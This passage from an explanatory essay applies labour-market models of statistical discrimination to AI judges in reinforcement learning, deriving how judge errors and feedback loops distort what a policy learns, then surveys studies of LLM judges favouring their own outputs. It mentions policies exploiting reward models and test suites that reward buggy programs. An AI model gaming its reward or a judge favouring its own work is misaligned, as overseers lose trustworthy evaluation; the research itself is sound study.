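return to investing = value of the job × (chance of getting it if qualified − chance if unqualified)

The difference in brackets is the discrimination index, J. "Discrimination" here has its older meaning of telling good from bad. J is 1 if employers accept every qualified worker and nobody else, and 0 if being qualified makes no difference to whether a worker is accepted. Workers invest if the return is at least as high as their cost.

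In equilibrium, employers' beliefs about each group are correct:

π = G(value of the job × J at the standard that employers choose when they believe π)

G(x) is the share of workers whose investment cost is x or less. If more than one value of π satisfies this equation, two groups that start out identical can end up with different values.

### A worked example

Coate and Loury analyze a simple case in which the test has three possible results. Only qualified workers pass, only unqualified workers fail, and either can get an unclear result. Suppose that 60% of qualified workers and 30% of unqualified workers get an unclear result. The better job is worth 1 to a worker, investment costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and an employer loses twice as much from a bad hire as it gains from a good one.

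Because bad hires cost so much, employers accept an unclear result only if the worker is at least two thirds likely to be qualified. In a group of 100 workers where half are qualified, 30 qualified and 15 unqualified workers get unclear results, so exactly two thirds of the workers with unclear results are qualified. Employers therefore accept a group's unclear results if they believe that at least half of the group is qualified.

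| | Employers accept unclear results | Employers refuse unclear results |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the job if qualified | 100% | 40% |
| Chance of the job if unqualified | 30% | 0% |
| J | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Share of the group that invests | 70% | 40% |
| Share of the group that gets the job | 79% | 16% |

If employers start out believing that 51% of Group A and 49% of Group B are qualified, they accept unclear results from A and reject them from B. In response, 70% of A and 40% of B invest. This gives employers even more reason to keep treating the groups as they did, so nothing changes from then on. The 2-percentage-point gap in belief has become a 30-point gap in actual qualifications and a 63-point gap in the share of each group that gets the better job.

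The employers' beliefs are accurate at this stage, and the test works equally well for both groups. Coate and Loury warn that an observer could easily mistake the difference between the groups for an inherent one. Employers also lose from this difference. If a good hire earns an employer 1, employers earn an average of 0.52 per worker from A and only 0.16 from B.

Even so, no single employer in the model can fix the problem. Workers invest before they know which employer they will meet, so one employer's leniency has almost no effect on whether they invest. But a dominant employer that understood the loop could try a lower standard and see whether more people became qualified.

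### What produces several equilibria

The example has two equilibria because employers' optimism and workers' investment reinforce each other. Optimistic employers accept unclear results, which makes investing more worthwhile for workers, and the extra investment justifies the optimism.

Leniency makes investing more worthwhile only because unclear results are more common among qualified workers. Suppose the rates were swapped, so that 30% of qualified and 60% of unqualified workers got unclear results. Accepting workers with unclear results would then help the unqualified more than the qualified, lowering J from 0.7 to 0.4. Investment would settle at 70% in both groups, whatever employers believed at the start.

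With the original test, both equilibria exist only if a bad hire costs the employer between about 1.3 and 4.7 times what the employer gains from a good hire. If the cost only equaled the gain, employers would accept unclear results from any group they believed to be at least one third qualified. Since 40% of workers invest even when employers refuse unclear results, employers would soon start to accept such results from B, and B would catch up.

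The starting beliefs must also fall on opposite sides of 50%. If employers began by believing that 90% of A and 51% of B were qualified, both groups would end up at 70%, so the initial bias would disappear even though it is much larger than the difference between 51% and 49%, which lasts forever.

When the signal can take any value on a scale, workers gain nothing from investing if the standard is so low that everyone gets the job or so high that nobody does. The gain is largest somewhere in between. Coate and Loury prove that at least two equilibria with some investment exist if, at some standard, the share of workers who would invest is larger than the share employers must believe are qualified to choose that standard. If no signal can prove a worker qualified, the belief that nobody in a group is qualified is also self-confirming. In the worked example, a pass proves that a worker is qualified,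 so even the harshest employers can't push investment below 40%.

An equilibrium is stable if small errors in belief die out as employers learn how many workers actually invested. Both equilibria in the example are stable. If employers mistakenly believe that 45% of B workers invested, they still reject those with unclear results, so 40% invest and the error disappears after one round. With a continuous signal, there is usually an unstable equilibrium between two stable ones. Like the 50% line, it is a threshold from which beliefs move away, rising if they start slightly above it and falling if they start slightly below.

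### Quotas and subsidies

A natural remedy is to make employers use the same standard for both groups, which would give both the same reason to invest. *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* (Jung, Kannan and colleagues, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion in a model of criminal justice. If a court counts a group's crime rate as evidence, its verdict depends partly on something the accused can't control, which distorts the incentive to obey the law. To minimize crime, the court should commit to the same threshold of evidence for everyone, even though knowing the accused's group would help it predict guilt.

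Coate and Loury think regulators could rarely enforce such a rule, because they would need to see everything the employer saw. They instead study quotas, which require employers to give the better job to the same share of each group.

In the worked example, employers accept 79% of A, so they have to raise B's rate or lower A's until the two match. Accepting B workers with unclear results raises B's rate to 58%. To close the remaining gap, employers can accept some B workers who failed or refuse some A workers with unclear results. Each failed worker they accept is a certain loss, but if B is a small minority, a few such losses cost less than turning away many good A workers. By Coate and Loury's formulas, accepting failed B workers is cheaper if A makes up more than about 81% of all workers.

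In that case, employers accept about half of the B workers who fail. An unqualified worker in B now gets the job 65% of the time, so J is only 0.35, and investment falls from 40% to 35%. Employers then have to accept even more B workers who fail, and investment ends up at 30%. Coate and Loury call this a patronizing equilibrium. Employers give both groups the better job at the same rate, but they correctly believe that B is less qualified, by a wider margin than before the quota. If the government lifts the quota, employers go back to refusing B's unclear results.

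The same quota succeeds if A makes up 70% of workers. Employers then lose less by rejecting some A workers with unclear test results while accepting all such B workers. The share of B workers who invest in training jumps to 70%. The share in A dips to about 58%, but as the groups become more alike, employers no longer need to reject workers with unclear results from either group, and both shares settle at 70%. The government can then lift the quota without changing this outcome. Coate and Loury also find conditions under which quotas always remove the stereotype, roughly when the test is not very informative or when the average worker would find training a poor investment even with the best incentives.

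They prefer to pay a bonus to workers from the disadvantaged group who get the better job, because the bonus raises the return to investing whenever the standard accepts some of them. In the example, a bonus worth 25% of the job's value would raise investment in B from 40% to 50%. Employers would then start to accept unclear results, and the government could phase out the bonus. A bonus does nothing if employers accept nobody from the group, since J is then zero. A subsidy to employers for each worker they take from B lowers the standard, and a large subsidy can weaken the incentive to invest, as a quota can.

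In Coate and Loury's model without quotas, group A loses nothing if group B catches up. Fang and Moro describe a later model by Moro and Norman (2004) in which A might lose, because wages depend on how scarce qualified workers are. When more of A's workers qualify, B's workers have less reason to qualify, so the groups can end up in different jobs even if neither would have two equilibria on its own.

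### When evaluators learn only about the people they choose

Biased evaluation can also last without any change in effort. Employers and customers learn mostly about the people they deal with, so a bias in whom they choose affects what they know.

Che, Kim and Zhong (2019), in *Statistical Discrimination in Ratings-Guided Markets*, describe an online market where buyers look for sellers and can see each seller's rating, good or bad. A seller's quality switches between high and low at random, at the same rate in both groups, so half of each group is always of high quality. After a sale, the platform may correct a wrong rating. Among sellers with a good rating,

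share of high quality = 1 − δ / (2δ + α × sales rate)

where δ is the rate at which quality switches and α is the chance that a sale corrects a wrong rating. With δ at 0.1 per month and α at 0.5, the share is 86% for sellers who make one sale a month and 75% for those who make 0.4. If buyers shift toward A's well-rated sellers, a good rating in A therefore becomes more trustworthy, which attracts more buyers. In B, a good rating comes to mean less, although B's sellers are just as good overall.

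This loop doesn't affect sellers with a bad rating. More sales make their rating more accurate too, but an accurate bad rating deters buyers, so extra attention to one group corrects itself. Unequal treatment of well-rated sellers can last if buyers and sellers find each other easily and the platform corrects ratings at a moderate speed. Equal treatment may then be unstable, so a small shift in attention can start the loop. Che and colleagues conclude that better matching and ratings may create discrimination in a market that had none.

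In all of these models, the beliefs that last are correct. Aigner and Cain argued that mistaken ones would not survive, because a firm that judged workers more accurately would make more money. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) shows how mistaken beliefs can survive anyway. Firms in its model take turns hiring, and each picks the candidate it expects to be best. They learn how to interpret each group's credentials from shared data on how past hires turned out. If the early data make a minority group look worse than it is, firms rarely hire from it and so rarely get the data that would correct them. An overestimate doesn't last as long, because firms hire the people they overrate and see how they perform. Hiring from the underrated group would produce information that benefits all later firms, but the firm doing the hiring would bear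 the risk alone.

The total loss from poor hiring choices depends heavily on the relative size of the groups. If they are equal, the loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of hires, so a hundred times as many hires lead to about ten times the loss, and the loss per hire shrinks toward zero. If one group is smaller, the expected loss grows roughly in proportion to the number of hires. Komiyama and Noda propose a subsidy for hiring from groups about which firms know little, ending once there are enough data. Its total cost hardly grows with the number of hires. They also examine the Rooney Rule, which requires employers to interview at least one minority candidate. The rule also produces information, but it can keep skilled majority candidates from being hired, so they recommend using it only temporarily.

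The kind of news a job produces can also affect whether a tiny initial difference between workers grows. Onuchic (2023), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, describes a model by Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici in which an employer chooses between two almost equally promising workers and tries the slightly more promising one first. In scientific research, most news is good, such as a discovery. If none arrives, the employer's opinion of the first worker falls, and the other soon gets a chance. For an airline pilot, most news is bad. As long as nothing goes wrong, the employer's opinion of the first pilot keeps rising, and the other may never get to fly.

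### Evidence for and against the models

Some evidence supports the assumption that tests can be less reliable for one group. Aigner and Cain cited findings that the Scholastic Aptitude Test, an American college entrance exam, predicted college grades less reliably for Black students than for white students. They still doubted that statistical theories explained much of the discrimination in labor markets.

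Field experiments with fictitious résumés come closer to measuring how much employers reward quality. Che and colleagues cite a study by Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in which résumés with white-sounding names got more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Better credentials also raised the callback rate more for white-sounding names. Coate and Loury's model predicts this difference if employers refuse one group the benefit of the doubt, but unequal reliability or unequal attention could also explain it. The experiment can't show whether real applicants respond by investing less, the step that completes Arrow's loop. Che and colleagues also cite evidence that ratings reduce discrimination in some settings.

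In *Racial Discrimination in the Labor Market*, Lang and Lehmann compared the theories with data on Black and white workers and found that none alone explains the main differences in both wages and employment. They suggest combining elements of several.

Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007), in *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action* (published in 2008 as *Experimenting with Affirmative Action*), tested the effect of a quota in the laboratory, where researchers can control costs and signals and watch people decide whether to invest. They easily reproduced the outcome in which the quota removes the stereotype, but not the patronizing equilibrium, because participants invested more than the theory predicted. They attribute this to a certainty effect, the tendency to overvalue a sure thing. In the three-result model, a qualified worker who faces lenient employers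 is certain to get the job, so people may invest even when the expected return is too low to justify it.

The timing of a quota's removal matters too. Komiyama and Noda cite a laboratory experiment by Dianat and colleagues (2020), in which the benefits of affirmative action didn't last if it ended before people had changed their beliefs.

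## Applying the economic models to AI judges

Workers in Coate and Loury's model invest less in a skill when employers are bad at rewarding it. A language model in training may also learn less of a skill that its judge is bad at rewarding, although it learns very differently from a worker.

Computer scientists have already applied these models to people who face a machine-learned classifier. *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market* (2017) models workers who see firms' hiring thresholds and adjust their investment. *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (2019) models people who invest in response to a classifier. *AI-AI Bias* (2024), which is about language models favoring text written by language models, cites Coate and Loury's paper. But no published work seems to apply Coate and Loury's model to an AI model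 that trains on a judge's scores, so the argument below is new and nobody has tested it as a whole.

### Who plays which part

The worker in the economic models corresponds to the policy, and the employer corresponds to the judge. A group of workers corresponds to a type of answer, such as chemistry answers or proofs by a particular method. Investment corresponds to the skill the policy learns in that type of answer, and the better job corresponds to the reward. The share of qualified workers in a group corresponds to the share of good answers among the policy's answers of that type.

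An employer's belief about a group corresponds to an AI judge's estimate of how good a type of answer will be before it processes the details. A judge with a low estimate for chemistry answers may reject an unclear one, even though it would have accepted an equally unclear physics answer. The low estimate may simply come from training data in which most chemistry answers were wrong.

### How a judge's errors slow learning

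J, the acceptance rate for good work minus the rate for bad work, determines both how much Coate and Loury's workers gain by investing and how much a policy learns from an imperfect judge.

Suppose the judge gives 1 to answers it accepts and 0 to the rest. The average reward for a bad answer is then the judge's false-positive rate, the share of bad answers it accepts. The average for a good answer is higher by J. If the true reward is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one, then, as Gupta and Joshi also write it,

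expected reward = false-positive rate + J × true reward

GRPO subtracts the average reward of the group, which is the false-positive rate plus J times the share of good answers. The false-positive rate cancels, leaving

expected advantage = J × (true reward − share of good answers)

before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. A judge with a J of 0.5 therefore gives half the signal of a perfect judge. At zero the policy learns nothing, and below zero it learns to give bad answers. The formula assumes that the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is good, so it doesn't cover a feature that the policy can learn to exploit.

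Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, tested this on about 10,000 Python problems with Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. They set J by randomly flipping unit test verdicts. The starting model solved about 12.8% of held-out problems on the first attempt. After two passes through the data, accuracy reached 20.8% with J at 1, 18.6% at 0.7 and about 15% at 0.3. It barely changed at 0 and fell to 0.2% at −0.1.

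The kind of error mattered too. With J at 0.3, a checker that rejected 70% of correct programs led to 16.0% accuracy, and one that accepted 70% of wrong programs led to 14.6%. Rad and colleagues' formula for the normalized signal, J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, may explain the difference. Early in training, when most programs are wrong, the first checker accepts very few, so its rewards vary less and its normalized signal is more than twice as strong as the second checker's.

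Weak test suites make errors of this kind even when researchers don't add them deliberately. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) used suites that accept some buggy programs but still separate correct programs from incorrect ones on average. Training did not amplify the false positives, as the theory predicts for a positive J. Close to half of the reward given in error still went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on certain tasks, so a good average J can hide tasks that need repair.

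J can also differ a lot between types of answer. Gupta and Joshi cite rule-based checkers that accept 86 to 93% of correct math answers but only 35 to 58% of correct answers to general-science questions. Suppose such a checker never accepts a wrong answer, so that J is 0.9 for math and 0.45 for science, and the policy starts out getting 20% right in both. In a simple form of policy gradient, the log-odds of a right answer rise at a speed proportional to

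J × p × (1 − p)

where p is the share of right answers. By the time the policy gets 80% of the math right, it gets only 50% of the science right, even though it started out equally good at both.

Longer training would close this gap, since both shares approach 100%, but with a KL penalty the gap would remain. The ideal policy under the penalty multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^(J/β), so with β at 0.3 it gets 83% of the math and 53% of the science right.

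If a judge instead favors a type of answer, for example by adding the same amount to good and bad proofs by induction, J doesn't change. The policy will use induction more often where it has a choice, but the bonus doesn't reward it for getting better at induction.

### A judge that never changes

The policy responds to a frozen judge but cannot change it. Suppose, as in Coate and Loury's example, that a judge accepts unclear answers of type A and rejects unclear answers of type B, so that J is 0.7 for A and 0.4 for B. The policy then learns B more slowly. In the labor market, employers would keep their standard for B high because the share of qualified workers in B is low. A frozen judge would still reject unclear B answers even if the policy eventually got 90% of its B answers right, which would make the judge's low expectation false.

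This is an investment response without a self-fulfilling belief. The KL penalty, the length of training and the difference in J limit the distortion.

Some runaway processes can occur even with a frozen judge. Rad and colleagues show that if several correct methods earn the same reward, a policy trained with their idealized version of GRPO without a KL penalty ends up using only the method that was most common at the start. Training reinforces the methods the policy already uses often more strongly, so a method with a 51% share eventually replaces one with 49%. A slight bias that reverses their order early on could decide which one remains. With a KL penalty, the exact solution keeps equally rewarded methods in their original proportions.

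### A judge that learns from the policy

Developers have good reason to update a judge. A reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's answers drift away from its training data, so developers retrain it on newer answers.

Suppose a developer sets the judge's standard for each type of answer based on how many recent answers of that type turned out to be good, with a stricter standard for types with poor records. If the stricter standard lowers J, the policy learns that type more slowly and its record stays poor. This has every part of Coate and Loury's loop, and the judge's estimate of each type's quality is accurate at every update.

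A judge that retrains on its own verdicts can do worse than an employer. Employers eventually see whether the people they hired can do the job, but the judge's new data show only that it rejected many answers of type B. Its belief can therefore stay wrong after the policy has become good at B. A similar problem may arise if developers collect human labels only for answers that the judge rated highly. As in Komiyama and Noda's hiring model, developers then rarely get the evidence that would correct an underestimate. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) describes how errors can drift toward rewards that are too high when a policy supplies its own rewards.

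Retraining an AI judge on labels from an outside source can correct its errors. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) retrained a small reward model over four rounds on the latest policy's answers, using a much larger reward model in place of human labelers. The gap between the two models' scores narrowed over the rounds, with smaller gains after the third. Policies that restarted from the original model each round did best, while those that continued from a version that had exploited an earlier reward model failed to recover. The experiment treated the larger model's judgments as correct, so it didn't test what happens when the labels themselves are biased.

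Jung and colleagues conclude that a court should hold every group to the same standard of evidence. This suggests that a judge could break the loop by holding every type of answer to the same standard. The recent record of a type of answer helps predict whether the next answer of that type is good, but a judge that uses this record may distort what the policy learns. A developer who recalibrates a judge purely for accuracy could therefore create the loop by accident.

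Using one standard for all types wouldn't help the science answers in the example above, because the checker reads them less reliably. Jung and colleagues find that their result needs further conditions to hold when the evidence is noisier for one group.

### Loop gain

How far a loop goes depends on how much of a distortion comes back at each update. Let b be the judge's original bias, for example a bonus of 0.1 for some feature. Training makes the feature more common, and in the simplest model the updated judge adds k times its current bonus to the original one:

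new distortion = b + k × old distortion

The distortion goes from b to b + kb, then to b + kb + k²b, and so on. If k is between 0 and 1, it approaches

total distortion = b / (1 − k)

With k at 0.5, the bonus of 0.1 grows toward 0.2 and nearly reaches it after five rounds. With k at 0.9, it grows toward 1.0 but takes 22 rounds to get 90% of the way. With k at 1, it grows by 0.1 every round without limit. When k is above 1, each increase is larger than the last. With k at 1.1, the bonus is 1.6 after ten rounds and would be more than 100 after fifty. Growth has to stop before then, perhaps because every answer already has the feature or because the judge has reached the top of its scale.

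The loop gain k is the product of how much more common the feature becomes for a given bonus, how much of that change gets into the judge's new training data, and how strongly the judge responds to those data. Halving any one of these halves k. If k was 0.9, halving it cuts the total distortion from 10 times the original bias to 1.8 times, whereas halving the original bias only halves the total. Forecasts become unreliable when k is close to 1 because small errors in k then change the result a lot. A k of 0.85 multiplies the bias by 6.7, and a k of 0.95 multiplies it by 20.

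### Tipping points

In practice, k is unlikely to stay constant. Under the exact solution with a KL penalty, a small change in the bonus changes a feature's share p by about p(1 − p)/β times that change. A loop can therefore be harmless while the feature is rare and run away once the feature is common enough.

Suppose a feature appears in 1% of the original model's answers and β is 0.1. After each round, developers retrain the judge on the policy's answers, and its bonus for the feature becomes b + 0.8 × the feature's current share. They then train a new policy from the original model. If b is 0.16, the feature settles at about 10% of answers, but if b is 0.17, it ends up in 99%. With a bonus of either 0.16 or 0.17, a judge would choose an answer with the feature over an equally good one without it about 54% of the time, and few audits could tell the two values apart.

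The loop gain in this example is 8 × p × (1 − p), which passes 1 when the feature's share reaches about 15%. Growth is slow near that point. In the runaway case, the share is only 17% after 15 rounds but reaches 97% by round 26. Removing the original bias at that stage, by setting b to zero, still leaves the feature in 95% of answers, because the judge's learned preference for a common feature is enough to keep it common.

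### Predictions that change what they predict

Machine-learning researchers study such loops as performative prediction, in which a prediction influences the outcome it is about. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects a customer to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. In the paper's simplest model, an outcome depends on a feature with strength μ and on the prediction with strength ε. Retraining settles at μ/(1 − ε), the same formula as for the linear loop.

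Retraining provably converges to a single stable point if a small change in the model causes a small enough change in the data and the loss function is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point. Large neural networks don't have such a loss, so the theorem is a guide to what matters but doesn't guarantee convergence for language models.

Feedback can also be negative, as when drivers crowd onto the route that a traffic app recommends. With k at −0.5, a distortion shrinks to two thirds of the original bias. Hard cutoffs can prevent a loop from settling. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that when decisions depend on whether a prediction passes a threshold, the data often change abruptly, and there may be no stable point. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, retraining alternates forever between predicting 0 and 1. A judge whose updates reward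 lists when they are rare and penalize them when they are common might push a policy back and forth in the same way.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic about strong feedback. If outcomes depend even slightly on something the model doesn't influence, such as the quality of a video, retraining can recover the ranking by quality however strong the model's influence is. This requires either penalizing large predictions or rescaling the predictions after each round.

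This reassurance only partly applies to AI judges, because a bias that persists from round to round is also a stable signal. Suppose a better answer deserves 1 point more than a worse one, and using a list earns a bonus of 0.1. If k is 0.5 for both, the loop doubles both amounts and no ranking changes. If k is 0.5 for quality and 0.9 for lists, the quality difference grows to 2 and the list bonus to 1, so the bonus rises from a tenth of the quality difference to half of it. The effect on rankings therefore depends on whether the loop feeds back the bias more strongly than quality.

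Hardt also shows that, in theory, retraining a language model on its own unselected output leaves it unchanged, so copying alone doesn't amplify a bias. If 10% of each round's data comes fresh from an undistorted source, an initial distortion falls to a tenth of its size in 22 rounds. But if developers also keep all the earlier data in the training pool, the same fall takes billions of rounds.

### Where the analogy is weak

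Workers weigh the cost of training against the pay they expect, and never invest if the cost exceeds the return. A policy has neither costs nor foresight, and changes only because training raises the probability of things it already does. In the idealized theory, a policy eventually learns the skill even if J is only slightly positive, given enough training and no KL penalty.

Even a perfect judge can't teach a policy a kind of answer that it never produces. A group of people with no qualified members could respond to a new scholarship, but a policy in that position needs demonstrations or easier problems before a better judge can help. A type of answer may therefore stay poor just because the policy started out badly, and an observer could easily mistake this for the effect of a judge's low expectations. The difference between workers and policies may be smaller for a model that can infer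 what its grader rewards, and experiments on models' beliefs test this directly.

Comparing answers to the same prompt also removes one kind of bias. If a judge scores every chemistry answer half a point too low, the half point cancels in both GRPO and DPO. This kind of bias matters a great deal in hiring because employers compare applicants from different groups for the same job.

Data filtering doesn't have this protection. Suppose a developer has equal numbers of physics and chemistry answers, whose true quality follows the same bell curve (mean 7, standard deviation 1), and keeps every answer the judge scores at least 7. The judge's half-point bias cuts chemistry's share of the training data from 50% to 38%. With a cutoff of 9, the share falls to 21%. Keeping the best answers to each prompt would avoid this.

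The cancellation also fails when harshness makes the judge reject every answer in a group, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group whose answers all receive the same reward. If a harsh standard lowers the acceptance rate from 20% to 5%, the share of groups of eight with no accepted answer rises from 17% to 66%.

A policy is limited by its capacity and by the skills that different types of answer share, rather than by investment costs. Coate and Loury's groups don't affect each other unless there is a quota, but a single network produces all of a policy's answers. Shang and colleagues show for a simple type of policy that training on one output also changes others, to the extent that they share features. If half of the signal for each subject carried over to the other, the signal for science in the earlier example would rise from 50% to 80% of the signal for math. Shared skills would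 then hide much of the judge's weakness in science. Limited capacity has the opposite effect, because the policy may give up some skill in badly rewarded answers to get better at well rewarded ones.

### What the argument predicts

The transfer from labor markets to AI training leads to several predictions that experiments could contradict:

- If a judge has a lower J for one type of answer, the policy should learn that type more slowly, even if the judge's average scores for the two types are equal. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt should change nothing in GRPO or DPO, but it should change the outcome of filtering with a single cutoff.
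- With a frozen judge and a fixed reference model, a distortion should level off. Continued growth from round to round should occur only if the judge, its data or the reference model also changes.
- A bias toward a behavior that the starting model almost never shows should have little effect until something makes the behavior more common, such as a few examples in the training data.
- Labels from an independent source should reduce amplification more than an equal number of labels from the judge itself.
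- Near a tipping point, training runs with almost the same initial bias should end up far apart, and correcting the judge afterward should not bring the policy back.

Developers could also estimate the loop gain, k, before a distortion gets large. Hardt shows that two successive changes are enough if the feedback stays constant. If a judge's bonus for a feature rises by 0.10 in one update and by 0.08 in the next, k is 0.08/0.10, or 0.8, and the bonus will eventually rise by a total of 0.5.

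## Tests of judges: self-preference and other measured biases

Researchers measure a judge's bias by showing it a fixed set of answers and checking whether its scores depend on anything besides quality. Much of this work concerns self-preference, a judge's tendency to score its own outputs higher than equally good outputs by others. Developers often use the same model, or two closely related models, to write training data and to judge the results, so a judge with this tendency would be grading outputs similar to its own.

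### Recognition or familiarity

One early explanation for self-preference was that models recognize their own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize news articles from two datasets. Each model then compared its own summary of an article with one by another model or a person. It picked the better summary or, in a separate test, the one it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time, and all three models tended to favor their own. When the two summaries swapped places, GPT-4 reversed its preference in 25% of pairs and Llama 2 in 89%, so the paper averages the scores over both orders.

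To test whether models prefer their own text because they recognize it, Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries. With 500 training articles, both models passed 90% accuracy, and self-preference rose in line with recognition. Judges slightly preferred the summaries from before this training, so better writing didn't explain the rise. In another test, the researchers labeled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels. On one dataset, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to whichever summary had their own label, but on the other the swap made no clear difference. The researchers accept that these results don't prove that recognition causes self-preference.

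A simpler explanation for self-preference is that judges favor familiar text. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, and a model's own outputs usually have low perplexity for that model. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied this with Chatbot Arena conversations in which people had voted for one of two answers. Four of the six judges whose perplexity they could calculate favored low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, and about equally strongly whether or not the judge had written them. They couldn't calculate perplexity for GPT-4, the judge with the strongest self-preference in their test.

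One study measured self-preference by comparing how often a judge agreed with human voters when they preferred its own answer and when they preferred another model's. GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time in the first case and 42.5% in the second. An unbiased judge could show a similar gap. Suppose a model's answers are better in 95% of pairs, and that people and the judge each pick the better answer 90% of the time, with independent mistakes. The judge would then agree with about 90% of the votes for its own answers and about 36% of the votes against them, because most of the votes against them would be mistakes.

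### Better answers, hard questions or real self-preference

A strong model may prefer its own answers simply because they are better. Researchers can rule out this explanation by looking only at questions where the judge's own answer was wrong and the competing answer was right. But a judge that got a question wrong is probably also bad at grading it, and might have chosen the wrong answer whichever model wrote it.

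*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of its vote a judge gives to its own answer when the alternative is better. It then replaces the judge's answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question and measures again. Only the excess in the first measurement counts as self-preference. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B gave 35.5% of its vote to its own wrong answers, only 0.3 percentage points more than it gave to other models' wrong answers.

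They reran four earlier studies this way, with 37,448 comparisons in total. Poor judgment on difficult items accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the older methods would have measured, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. On the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had used, the effect reversed, and GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries a share of the vote 18 to 23 points lower than it gave other models' inferior summaries.

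Some judges keep a substantial bias that doesn't show in the averages. On MATH-500, a set of math problems, measured self-preference fell by 99% on average, partly because several judges fell below zero and offset the others. Qwen2.5-72B still favored its own wrong answers by 20 points, though on only 20 questions. On MMLU, the excess grew steadily with model size within the Qwen2.5 family, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 points at 72 billion. Llama 3.3 70B had an excess of 23.3 points. A developer who picks the most capable judge may therefore get one of the more self-preferring ones.

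Larger models might make more convincing mistakes, in which case another model's wrong answer isn't a fair substitute. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer and, separately, only substitutes from models of similar ability. Both checks gave similar results, with more uncertainty. A harder problem is that other AI models decided which answers were inferior on the open-ended tasks.

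*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead compares answers of equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 models' answers to 100 questions on a 10-point scale, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other. Self-preference is how often a judge picks its own answer from an equal pair, minus a baseline from equal pairs that don't include its answers. A judge must also pick the better answer in at least 80% of clearly unequal pairs, because one that chose at random would otherwise appear unbiased. In this test too, more capable judges were often no less biased than weaker ones, and sometimes more biased.

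This design depends heavily on which answers count as equal. GPT-5's and Gemini's scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the tolerance. When three human experts sorted 1,000 deliberately difficult cases by quality, their groupings matched the automatic ones for 79.8% of pairs. That is respectable for borderline cases, but the method may have misclassified about a fifth of these pairs as equal or unequal.

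The effect of the remaining self-preference on training also depends on its form. In best-of-N and GRPO, all the candidates come from the same policy, so a fixed bonus for authorship would cancel out. A preference for familiar phrasing would still affect how the candidates rank, because some of the policy's answers will sound more like the judge's own writing than others.

### What a label does

Style and quality are hard to separate in ordinary text, so *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used selections of prewritten sentences instead. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose 20 ingredients for a story from the same list of 200 sentences, and did this 30 times. From the choices alone, a simple classifier identified the model that had made them 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. The ten models then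 scored all 300 selections on a 7-point scale, with the source hidden.

Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher scores on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but most of the other judges also rated its selections highly. Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge. They also excluded two judges that gave one of two neighboring scores at least 81% of the time. The average gap was then 0.003 points, or 0.18 with those two judges included. Individual judges still varied a lot, so an average near zero doesn't show that each one is unbiased.

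Telling the judges who had made a selection had a much clearer effect. The label "your own selection" raised scores by 0.43 points compared with the label "another language model", and whether the label was true made no detectable difference. All ten judges shifted in this direction, but Claude Opus 4.7 did so by raising its scores for selections labeled as its own, and GPT-5.5 by lowering its scores for those labeled as another model's. In a follow-up with research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 on a 10-point scale but lowered the feasibility score by about 0.1.

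A blind test can therefore miss a bias that appears in use, for example when a developer asks a model to review a draft that the prompt identifies as the model's own. Grading by separate criteria doesn't guarantee fairness either. Chae and colleagues cite work by Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) on self-preference in judges that use rubrics.

Judges that look at images show a similar bias. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had 12 models write captions for 4,500 images and then score one another's captions, which produced about 1.3 million scores. They put the scores on a common scale and compared how the judges rated each model's captions. All 12 judges gave their own captions unusually high scores.

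Koyama and colleagues measured how far a judge's rating of its own captions stands out from the other judges' ratings, but not how many points the bias adds. InternVL2.5-8B scored 3.02, close to the maximum of about 3.3 possible with 12 judges, so most of the disagreement about its captions came from its own ratings. Some of this may be error rather than favoritism, since a model that misreads a picture when writing a caption may misread it the same way when scoring the caption. The study also found that LLaVA-1.5 favored captions by other LLaVA models, perhaps because these models share components and training data.

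### Favoring a model's students

If judges like familiar writing, they should also favor models trained on the judges' outputs. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered the same 30,000 prompts, and Li and colleagues trained a separate copy of a smaller model, Mistral 7B, on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the Mistral copies against one another.

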